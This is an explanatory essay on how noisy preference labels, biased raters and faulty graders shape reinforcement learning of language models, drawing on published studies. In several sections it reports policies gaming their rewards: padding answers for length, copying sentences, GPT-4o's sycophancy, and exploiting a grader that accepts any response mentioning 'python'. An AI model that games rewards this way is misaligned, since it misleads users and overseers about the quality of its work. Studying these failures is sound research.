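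The two estimates of 25% rely on models that learned from the labels they were checking. A label that contradicts the general pattern may be a mistake or a sincere minority view. Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 label the validation set too. It agreed with the human label on 96% of the 500 pairs with the strongest support from the ten reward models, 54% of pairs with a score gap near zero, and only 16% of the 500 with the least support. Unless GPT-4 shares the ten models' biases, their scores do help identify wrong labels.

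### Random flips shrink the gap

Let P be the probability that an error-free labeller prefers response a to response b, and suppose each label flips with probability e. The dataset then shows a as the winner with probability

observed P = (1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e)P.

Given enough data, the reward model fits this observed preference. For a true reward gap of 2, P is sigmoid(2) = 0.88. If e is 0.2, the observed preference is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.88 = 0.73, and the fitted gap is log(0.73 / 0.27) = 0.99. Even if every error-free labeller would choose a, the observed preference is only 0.8, so no fitted gap can exceed log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39.

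| True gap | Fitted gap at e = 0.2 | Fitted gap at e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.32 | 0.39 |
| No limit | 1.39 | 0.41 |

The better response keeps the higher score as long as e is below 0.5, but the scores can't match every entry in the table. If three responses are spaced 2 points apart, the flipped labels imply a gap of 0.99 between neighbours and only 1.32 between the two ends, although the two smaller gaps add up to 1.98. The reward model's scores can only approximate these gaps, but they still preserve the order if every pair appears equally often.

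In PPO, smaller gaps between reward scores have much the same effect as a larger KL coefficient, because the scores shrink while the penalty doesn't. The average reward also rises less for the same improvement in the policy. In GRPO, shrinking every gap by the same factor cancels out when the algorithm divides by the spread of the rewards.

Estimation error is a problem for both algorithms. Flipping labels with probability e multiplies the observed preference's distance from one half by 1 − 2e, while the sampling error stays about the same. Detecting a small preference therefore takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, which is 2.8 times as many at e = 0.2 and 25 times as many at e = 0.4. A reward network trained on too few labels may memorise the wrong ones. Once trained, it gives the same response the same score every time, so a random labelling error becomes a fixed error in the reward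 that the policy can exploit.

Flipped labels in the test set also make a reward model look less accurate than it is. If a fraction e of the labels are flipped and the model ranks a fraction A of pairs correctly, its measured accuracy is e + (1 − 2e)A. At e = 0.2, a model that is right 82% of the time scores 69%, the accuracy that Huang and colleagues reported for their largest reward model.

### A consistent bias changes the order

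Now suppose a fifth of the labels come from people who always choose the longer response, and the rest are correct. If a is the shorter response, it wins in the dataset with probability 0.8P, which is below one half whenever P is below 0.625. The reward model then ranks the longer response higher in every pair where the shorter one is better by less than log(0.625 / 0.375) = 0.51 points. If the two are equally good, the longer one wins 60% of the time and scores log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405 points more. Collecting more labels from the same mix of people reduces the random error in these scores but does not correct the ranking.

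The effect on the policy can be much larger than the effect on the labels. The policy that maximises the KL-penalised reward is

optimal π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp( r(y) / β ),

where π_ref is the reference model. The odds of one response against another therefore change by a factor of exp(gap / β). With a gap of 0.405 and β at 0.05, the factor is about 3,300. If the reference model writes the longer of two equally good answers 1% of the time, the optimal policy writes it 97% of the time. Real runs usually stop well short of the optimum, as Ziegler and colleagues found after two million samples, but the updates point in this direction.

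Honest disagreement can have the same result. If 60% of labellers prefer longer answers and 40% prefer shorter ones, the fitted gap is again 0.405, and a policy that starts with an even mix would end up writing long answers nearly every time. 40% of people would then get answers they don't want, even though nobody mislabelled anything. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) criticises alignment methods that collapse several acceptable answers into one target in this way. More careful labelling would not help, but a policy that asked users which kind of answer they wanted might.

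### Adding errors on purpose

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) measured the effect of known error rates in preference labels. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO) rather than reinforcement learning. DPO applies a Bradley-Terry loss directly to the policy's probabilities for the two labelled responses, without a separate reward model or fresh samples during training. The policy had 770 million parameters and was trained to summarise Reddit posts and respond to requests for help. The preference labels came from an 11-billion-parameter reward model, whose judgements were treated as correct. Gao and colleagues corrupted between 5% and 50% of these labels, trained the policy, and used the uncorrupted reward model to compare the policy's answers with those from before training.

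When the error rate was below 30%, each extra 10 percentage points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The 30-point drop reported in the abstract comes from this upper range. At a 45% error rate, the policy still won more than half its comparisons, and at 50% it won fewer than half.

The factor (1 − 2e)² plausibly explains the accelerating loss. For close comparisons, labels with 20% flips carry about as much information as a clean dataset 36% of the size. The equivalent size falls to 16% at 30% flips, 4% at 40%, and 1% at 45%. If each halving of the data lowers performance by a similar amount, the damage per point of error should grow roughly as Gao and colleagues saw.

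They tested uniform flips, errors concentrated on close pairs, and random noise added to the scores. All three did similar harm, so they conclude that the harm depends on the rate of error rather than the type. This holds only for unsystematic errors, since none of the three favoured long or flattering answers. *PLC-DPO* (2026) also uses random swaps, at rates up to 30%. A method that does well on such tests may still fail on a biased dataset.

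Gao and colleagues found that a stronger KL term did not protect their policies from label noise and sometimes made them worse. This makes sense if flipped labels had already weakened the preference signal, because a stronger KL term further limits how much the policy learns from it. Filtering out low-confidence pairs helped with some kinds of noise.

### Repairing real labels

To study the errors already in HH-RLHF, Wang and colleagues sorted its pairs by the average score gap from their ten reward models, divided them into ten equal parts, and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the lowest two parts did worse than guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two were right about half the time. The other six parts produced much better models, though the part with the widest gaps did not produce the best one. Reversing the labels in the lowest two parts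 made those pairs useful training data.

The result for the lowest parts follows partly from how the researchers selected the pairs. The labels on these pairs contradicted the usual pattern, so a model that learned only from them would be expected to learn the opposite pattern, whether the labels were mistakes or minority views. The reinforcement learning runs are better evidence that the repairs helped. Wang and colleagues ran PPO without a KL penalty. With the ordinary reward model, the policy's KL divergence rose steeply late in training and fluctuated sharply. With three reward models trained on reversed or softened labels, the divergence rose linearly and perplexity stayed fairly steady. Bad labels may therefore cause some of the instability that practitioners blame on the optimiser. In GPT-4-turbo's evaluations, the new policies were also clearly safer on hostile prompts, but improved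 less in helpfulness. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports a similar benefit from leaving out doubtful pairs, and *RLTHF* reports one from reversing them before DPO.

The softened labels come from label smoothing, which treats each label as only 1 − α certain:

loss = −(1 − α) log sigmoid(gap) − α log sigmoid(−gap).

This equals the average loss under random flips at rate α, so smoothing shrinks the fitted gaps just as flips do. Smoothing helps because pushing the predicted probability of a wrong label toward 1 no longer keeps lowering the loss. A developer could undo the shrinkage by instead fitting e + (1 − 2e) × sigmoid(gap) to the labels, which would recover the true gap of 2 in the earlier example. This requires that e be known and be the same for every pair. Wang and colleagues consider methods that assume a uniform error rate a poor fit for preference data, where some pairs are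 much harder to judge than others.

Pan and colleagues let the error rate vary. Their method, SelectiveRM, matches labelled responses to the reward model's predictions for responses of similar meaning, and can leave a chosen share of the data unmatched, which drops the labels that fit worst. They prove a tighter bound on the error against true preferences and report better results than earlier methods on several benchmarks. The method should work best on isolated mistakes. If most labellers favour long answers, their labels agree with the surrounding data and stay in, while the labels of the few who judged correctly look like outliers.

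### Length and copying

Length is a well-studied source of bias, although a preference for longer answers is not always a mistake, since they can contain more information. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on three preference datasets. They then replaced the learned reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

reward = 1 − | length / target − 1 |.

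| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Human annotators | Upvotes | Generated automatically |
| Mean tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

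Singhal and colleagues estimated the share of the reward gain not due to length by sorting responses into bins 20 tokens wide and comparing rewards before and after training within each bin. The estimate for WebGPT was 2%, but it is based on few comparable responses because those from before and after training hardly overlapped in length. A run with a stronger KL penalty had more overlap and gave an estimate of 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

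The labels favoured longer responses only slightly, but the reward models' scores correlated strongly with length. Balancing the WebGPT pairs by length removed the correlation and lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, so the model had learned little apart from length. On RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation, which was still 0.62.

The win rates come from language models imitating human judges, and these models may themselves favour length. Such a preference can't fully explain the win rates, because the length-only policy on WebGPT averaged 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

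People checking real labels have also found such biases. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), four annotators who did not see the original labels reviewed Anthropic's comparisons that a statistical method had flagged for length or sycophancy bias. The paper concludes that these biases are not uncommon.

In the summarisation work of Ziegler and colleagues, the labels were biased towards copying. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copied sentences. After 60,000 labels, the policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles. Copying does help accuracy, and the researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries accurate. But they suspected that some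 labellers mainly checked for copying because it was quick. The average reward could not reveal this bias because the reward model was trained on the same labellers' judgements.

### A reversed sign

During the same project, a code change reversed the sign of the reward. The intended objective was r − β × KL. Reversing all of it would give −r + β × KL, which rewards the policy for drifting and would normally produce gibberish. But the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, presumably leaving −r − β × KL, so the policy kept writing natural English while learning to produce whatever labellers rated lowest. Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the policy soon produced only that, even from innocent prompts. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

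This error had the same effect as setting e to 1 in the flip formula, although the labels did not cause it. The observed preference becomes 1 − P, and a gap of 2 becomes −2. Labels that are always wrong contain as much information as labels that are always right, so training works equally well in the wrong direction. If the code had logged the reversed score, the average reward would have risen as usual. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting every labeller stop a run.

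### Ratings that favoured flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which until then had limited sycophancy.

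OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not blame the ratings alone, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, had placed more of the blame on the ratings and said that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Automated evaluations looked good before the release, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company decided to rely on the evaluation and A/B test results. Its A/B tests partly repeated the bias in the reward because they use thumbs ratings, among other measures, and a policy trained to earn users' approval should score well on those ratings.

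### A reward for goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a faulty reward with a less harmful effect. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI later found that a "Nerdy" personality setting, which produced 2.5% of responses, accounted for 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward for this personality was higher for responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for other responses to the same problem. OpenAI does not say whether that reward came from human labels, so this systematic reward error may not have been a labelling error.

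The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. The reward applied only when that prompt was present, but mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI then found many examples with the same words in the supervised training data for GPT-5.5. It describes a loop in which a model's rewarded responses become examples for later training. Users and employees noticed the problem by reading what the models wrote, while no evaluation score collapsed and no training metric spiked.

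### Whether reinforcement learning is more sensitive to labels

People often say that reinforcement learning is more sensitive to label errors than supervised fine-tuning. The argument is that a supervised model imitates its data, so if 1% of its examples are bad, about 1% of its answers will be too. Reinforcement learning instead moves the policy towards whatever scores higher, so a slight bias can take a behaviour from 1% to 97%, as in the length example. The argument assumes that the reward model carries the error over to new responses, training continues long enough, and no other part of the reward counteracts the bias.

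Reinforcement learning should be more sensitive than supervised learning to systematic errors but less sensitive to random ones, provided there are enough labels to average over. If a random 20% of training examples are wrong, a supervised model that fits them will be wrong about 20% of the time. If a random 20% of preference labels are flipped, the better response still scores higher, and the policy can learn to give it nearly every time. Averaging doesn't correct a wrong answer key for a mathematics problem, because the same wrong answer earns the reward every time.

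The experimental evidence for this argument is limited. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, took 1,000 pairs of responses giving medical or financial advice and marked the harmful response in every pair as the better one. They trained two existing reward models on these pairs. They also trained the underlying language models, either with DPO on the same pairs or with supervised fine-tuning on the harmful responses. The table shows how often the harmful response ranked higher in 799 new pairs from eight areas of advice.

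| Base model and training data | Language model before | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Reward model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, medical | 24.8% | 54.2% | 66.8% | 87.6% |
| Llama, financial | 24.8% | 56.1% | 71.2% | 95.5% |
| Qwen, medical | 22.5% | 46.3% | 30.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen, financial | 22.5% | 47.4% | 30.9% | 95.7% |

The reward models started at 0%, so they changed the most. (For Llama with financial data, the paper also gives 97.6%.) The problem would have been hard to detect with a general benchmark, since the two Llama reward models lost only about 5 points overall on RewardBench 2. Even labels without errors had side effects. When Puri and Prakash trained the Llama reward model to favour the politer of two sound medical answers, it ranked harmful advice higher in 9.5% of the new pairs, and its average margin in favour of sound advice shrank from 37 points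 to 3.

These results do not settle the question. Puri and Prakash ranked responses by reward for the reward models and by average log-probability per token for the language models, which are not equivalent measures. They trained no policy against the altered reward models, and they inverted every label, far more than an ordinary error rate would. DPO also changed Qwen less than supervised fine-tuning did. Of the answers the trained language models wrote, between 1.2% and 8% were harmful after supervised fine-tuning, and none of 800 were harmful after DPO.

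Puri and Prakash summarise a closer comparison from 2026 work by Jørgenvåg and colleagues. GRPO with a language model as grader produced more harmful behaviour than supervised fine-tuning on the same number of samples, but only after a short warm-up. The need for a warm-up fits the earlier arithmetic on rare behaviours, because a faulty reward can't reinforce a response that the policy never produces, whereas supervised fine-tuning can train the model on that response directly.

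## How wrong answer keys and faulty graders affect training

A grader can reward a wrong response (a false positive) or withhold the reward from a right one (a false negative). A wrong answer in the key usually causes both, because the grader then rejects the right answer and accepts one particular wrong answer. Researchers disagree about how much grading error training can tolerate. Some have reported large gains from random rewards, while others call wrong labels destructive. Much of the disagreement comes from treating different kinds of error as the same.

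### How often graders err

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grader errors. Programs that compare a final answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, such as 0.5 when the key has 1/2. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Language models used as graders tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong answers. Unit tests for code also let wrong programs through, although tests written by a language model mostly err by rejecting working ones.

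On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based grader had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives. A language model grading the same benchmark had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. These errors change the average reward. If FP and FN are the two error rates,

measured pass rate = FP + (1 − FP − FN) × true pass rate.

At a true pass rate of 50%, the measured pass rate is 45% with the rule-based grader and 59% with the language model. If the policy improves to 60%, the measured rate rises by 9 points with the rule-based grader but only 5 with the language model. The factor in brackets, often written J, is the share of a real improvement that appears in the measured rate. If J is zero, the reward is unrelated to correctness, and if J is negative, wrong answers earn more reward on average than correct ones.

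### Gains from random and wrong rewards

The best-known evidence that labels hardly matter comes from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025). The paper trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with GRPO and changed only the reward rule.

| Response earns 1 point if | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| It matches the correct answer | 29.1 points | 15.3 points |
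| It matches the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 | – |
| It matches a wrong answer | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| It contains an answer in a box | 13.8 | 10.3 |

To get the wrong answers, the researchers sampled 64 responses to each problem from the starting model, took the most common answer, and kept the problems where that answer was wrong.

The gains mostly did not carry over to other model families. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random or wrong rewards. The gains were also much smaller on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models. There, rewards other than the correct one changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

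One explanation is that training made a useful behavior more common. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes its reasoning as Python code, although it can't run the code. It did so in 65% of responses before training and in over 90% afterwards. Before training, its accuracy was 60.9% with code and 28.0% without, or 49.4% overall. If every response used code and accuracy with code stayed the same, overall accuracy would be 60.9%. The increase in code use can therefore explain at most 11.5 of the 21.4 points gained from coin-toss rewards, unless the code reasoning also improved.

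A random reward doesn't favour code, so something else in training must. Shao and colleagues, in their 2026 revision, point to clipping. Random rewards raise each token's probability as often as they lower it. But clipping soon blocks further increases for a rare token, while decreases still apply and bring its probability back down. A token that starts at 0.9 has an upper bound of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never blocks its increases. Common tokens therefore tend to gain at the expense of rare ones, and the policy does more of what it already did most often.

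*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) agrees that clipping lowers entropy under random rewards, but finds that lower entropy is not enough to improve accuracy. According to Gupta and Joshi, it also reports gains in models outside the Qwen family and concludes that the clipping effect is too small to provide a learning signal.

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiments and again found gains for Qwen and losses for Llama. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama. On a new benchmark that no model could have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to training that activates memorised shortcuts.

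Part of the gain may also come from a starting score that was too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that Qwen's accuracy dropped sharply when its official chat template was used, so the measured baseline probably understates what the model could do. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results. They argue that training should at least beat putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

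These explanations are compatible, and all of them depend on the starting model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) demonstrates this directly by training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, although neither the reward nor the string had anything to do with mathematics. Random rewards can apparently strengthen a skill the model already has when the prompt calls it up.

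A gain on a Qwen mathematics model is therefore poor evidence that the labels were good. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends running a random-reward baseline and testing on several model families.

### Wrong labels that were right

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked by hand 20 of the supposedly wrong labels that Shao and colleagues had used and found that eight were correct. Some were for problems with several valid answers where the original key listed only one, and others were in a different format from the key.

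They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, and used a program and a second check by GPT-5 to find labels that matched one. They removed these labels, 16.4% of the total, which left 12,769 problems. Not all the removed labels were correct, since GPT-5 Pro could be wrong, but discarding a few wrong labels does no harm here. It would matter more if the filter missed correct labels, which it may have done. If only 16.4% of the labels were correct, a sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct labels about 1% of the time. However, the researchers found no errors by the GPT-5 judge in a final sample of 100.

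Training on the cleaned set of wrong labels left Qwen2.5-Math-7B 9.0 points behind training on correct labels on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another competition. The wrong labels did no better than rewarding any boxed answer. The damage grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Wrong labels also narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. The model trained on them beat the starting model on single attempts, but fell up to 6.1 points behind when both had several attempts per problem.

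The results of the two studies are closer than their conclusions. Training on wrong labels instead of correct ones lowered MATH-500 accuracy by 5.0 points in the experiments of Shao and colleagues and by 9.0 points in those of Zhu and Kang. The correct labels mixed in with the earlier study's wrong ones seem to explain less than half of this difference, though Zhu and Kang consider them the main cause. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, accuracy fell by about 0.09 points for each extra percentage point of wrong labels, so replacing those correct labels, 16.4% of the total, should lower accuracy by about 1.5 points. Differences in learning rate and training length may explain some of the rest.

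The more practical test used BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. The researchers drew 600 training examples and corrected 372 of them, or 62%. They trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on each version and tested them on a separately corrected benchmark. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original labels. The label errors were real mistakes by human annotators, and the result held for large models from several families, so contamination of a mathematics benchmark can't explain it.

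### A higher reward for worse answers

In the mathematics runs, average reward was 149% higher with wrong labels than with correct ones, and entropy was 9% lower on average. Someone comparing the runs by reward would therefore have preferred the one that was learning wrong answers.

The way the wrong labels were chosen explains most of this. Each was the starting model's most common answer to a problem it usually got wrong. Suppose the policy answers 12 in 40% of its responses and 15, the correct answer, in 16%. The same policy then has an average reward of 0.40 if the key lists 12 and 0.16 if it lists 15, so the gap exists before the first update.

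Training then widens this gap. In the two-behaviour policy from the earlier explanation of flat stretches, the probability p of the rewarded behaviour grows at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p)², which is about three times as large at 40% as at 16%. The probability of answering 12 therefore approaches 1 sooner, the reward rises faster, and entropy falls because the policy has stopped sampling other answers. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop.

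The fall in entropy would have been little help as a warning, because entropy also falls in healthy runs and a 9% difference is visible only in comparison with a second run that has better labels. Accuracy on problems with verified answers revealed the fault, since in the wrong-label run it peaked at around step 200 of 600 and then declined.

A grader that is too lenient can cause the same problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, in which incomplete tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points and changed accuracy on held-out problems by 0.20.

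### Random errors on coding problems

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) conclude in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that training can tolerate some grading errors. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 MBPP problems, each with three unit tests, and sampled a group of 16 responses per problem. A response's reward was the share of tests it passed. To simulate a faulty grader, they chose a fraction of the groups at random and reversed every test result in them, redrawing this noise each time a problem came up. They measured progress on 90 other problems with noise-free grading.

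| Groups reversed | Seeds | Mean reward late in training | Change, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.890 | – | – |
| 5% | 3 | 0.882 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

With up to 20% noise, the measured losses are at most one point, but the intervals include losses of 3 or 4 points. These intervals reflect only differences between seeds on the same 90 problems, so the uncertainty about new problems is larger. At 50% noise, the mean score was 0.355, below the untrained model's 0.487, and scores varied widely between seeds.

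Two features of the setup make the task easier than it would normally be with a noisy reward. Responses without a code block lost 0.25 points, and the noise did not affect this penalty, so the model had a reliable incentive to produce code even in the noisiest runs. MBPP's own tests also accept some wrong programs, so even the noise-free grader is imperfect.

The outcome changed when the researchers reversed the same fraction of results in a less orderly way. The table shows the best score for each kind of run at 10% noise.

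| What the noise reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for a whole group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test for a whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for a single response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test for a single response | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors on single responses lowered scores by 3 to 5 points, compared with about 1 point for errors on whole groups. Most of these settings had only one or two seeds, but both models showed the same pattern.

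### Why errors on single responses do more harm

Take a group in which every reward is reversed, so that r becomes 1 − r. The group's mean m becomes 1 − m, and each response's distance from the mean changes from r − m to −(r − m). The standard deviation stays the same, so every advantage A becomes −A. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A.

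At p = 0.2, the average update still points in the correct direction, at 60% of its full size. Problems also repeat. With 48 problems per step, each of the 374 came up about 33 times by step 260, and the update had the correct sign about 26 of those times. Plesner and colleagues warn that clipping and the Adam optimiser both complicate this analysis. The formula explains why the policy still learns, but it doesn't predict how much accuracy is lost.

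Errors can also affect single responses independently. Suppose one response in a group of eight is right, rewards are 0 or 1, and each reward is reversed independently with probability 0.1. The right response receives 0.9 points on average and the seven wrong ones receive 0.7 in total, so 44% of the expected reward goes to wrong answers. Reversing all the rewards in a group together, with the same probability, also gives 44%. The two kinds of error differ in their effect only after GRPO compares the responses with each other.

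| One right response in eight, 10% noise | Whole groups reversed | Single responses reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward that goes to wrong responses | 44% | 44% |
| Positive advantage that goes to wrong responses | 10% | 37% |
| Expected advantage of the right response (2.65 without noise) | 2.12 | 1.86 |
| Chance of an update if all eight are wrong | 0% | 57% |

When a whole group's rewards are reversed, the seven wrong responses each get a small advantage of 0.38. When a single wrong response gets a point by mistake, its advantage can be as large as the right one's. Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, would make the expected push equal in both schemes, at 80% of the noise-free value, but the errors on single responses would still make the updates noisier.

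The last row matters most on hard problems. If all eight responses are wrong, the group has no gradient, even if all its rewards are reversed. With independent errors, however, the chance that at least one wrong response gets a point is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. If only one does, its advantage is 2.65, as large as if it had solved the problem. Each wrong response is equally likely to get the point, so these updates cancel on average, but they add noise and let the policy drift in the way that lowers entropy.

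False positives should therefore be worse than false negatives on problems that the policy rarely solves, because there are many more wrong responses to reward by mistake. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Rad and colleagues that supports this. With J at 0.3 in both cases, a coding model reached 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without noise. Plesner and colleagues also varied the two rates separately, but they note that their design can't show which type of error is worse, because they applied noise to whole groups and swapping the rates then leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged.

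### Errors that repeat

Real graders usually give the same verdict on the same answer every time, so their errors do not average out when training revisits a problem.

On any one problem, a wrong key does the most harm when it matches a mistake the policy often makes. If the policy gives the listed wrong answer in 40% of responses, almost every group of 16 contains a match, so training reinforces the mistake almost every time the problem comes up. If the policy gives it once in 1,000 responses, only 1.6% of groups contain a match. In the other groups, every response scores 0 and there is no gradient, so the problem is mostly wasted rather than harmful.

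The share of wrong labels can differ widely from the share of wrong rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that used the policy's majority answer as the answer key. Only 37% of these labels were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong responses didn't match the wrong label either.

Zhu and Kang replaced every answer in a training set with a random integer from 1 to 1,000. Accuracy ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model, worse than with wrong labels taken from the model itself. Because the set had no correct keys, the only updates came from accidental matches, and a lone match in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.87. Labels taken from the model's own wrong answers at least reward ordinary, complete solutions. Random keys mixed into a mostly correct dataset would probably do much less damage.

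Reversing the reward for a question has a different effect, since it rewards every wrong answer equally. Gupta and Joshi report that when Lv and colleagues reversed the reward for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. The very low starting score suggests that much of the rise came from learning to present answers in a form the grader could read. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the reward was reversed for 30% of questions.

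The most dangerous errors are false positives that the policy can reliably trigger, because training can make them frequent even if they are rare at the start. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, also covered in the review, a grader accepted any response containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the flaw. When the flaw worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

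Plesner and colleagues may have seen something similar when they replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The policy's best score was 0.900 with real tests and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, the true score peaked at 0.704 at step 39, then declined while the grader's reward kept rising. Both graders accepted over 90% of correct results, so the smaller one apparently did worse because it accepted too many wrong ones. However, each run had only one seed, and the researchers measured each grader on responses from the policy it trained, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

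### Where the results agree

The dispute is partly about the word "noise". Plesner and colleagues studied random errors that change each time a problem is revisited, while Zhu and Kang studied wrong labels that stay the same and match the model's own mistakes. Both results can be right, because random errors at moderate rates slow learning but may reduce final performance only slightly, whereas repeated errors train the policy to give wrong answers. Even repeated errors do limited harm when they affect few problems, as the 1.5-point loss at 10% wrong labels shows.

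None of the studies supports a general safe error rate. The finding that training tolerates error rates up to 20% comes from one model on 90 short coding problems, where each error affected a whole group of responses. The same rate would probably do more harm if the errors affected single responses. The evidence is also narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and Qwen models' scores can rise even when the rewards carry no information.

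### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, the training code can in principle undo their average effect. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways. The backward correction replaces the observed reward r with

corrected r = (r − FP) / (1 − FP − FN).

The corrected reward equals the true reward on average. For example, if a grader accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of right ones, the corrected reward is 1.29 for an accepted response and −0.14 for a rejected one. A right response then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 ≈ 1, and a wrong one averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 ≈ 0.

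The correction amplifies noise because it divides by J. At J = 0.2, it multiplies every random error by five. It has no effect if the code applies it before GRPO's normalisation, which cancels both the subtraction and the division, so the code has to correct the advantages after normalisation.

The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It can give an accepted response a weight of FN and a rejected one a weight of −(1 − FN), here 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is then 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a right response and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J, for a wrong one. The policy therefore moves away from wrong responses and towards right ones. Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by sending some rejected responses to a second grader, and found this correction the more stable of the two under heavy noise.

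Gupta and Joshi report that its gain was 10.8 points with artificial false negatives that depended on the answer's format, but only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real graders. Both corrections assume one error rate for all right responses and one for all wrong responses.

A fixed wrong key violates this assumption. Suppose half the keys are wrong, so that FN is 0.5 and the weights are 0.5 and −0.5. On a problem with a wrong key, the right answer always gets −0.5 and the wrong answer in the key always gets 0.5. The correction changes the size of the update but not its direction, because it doesn't identify which problems have wrong keys.

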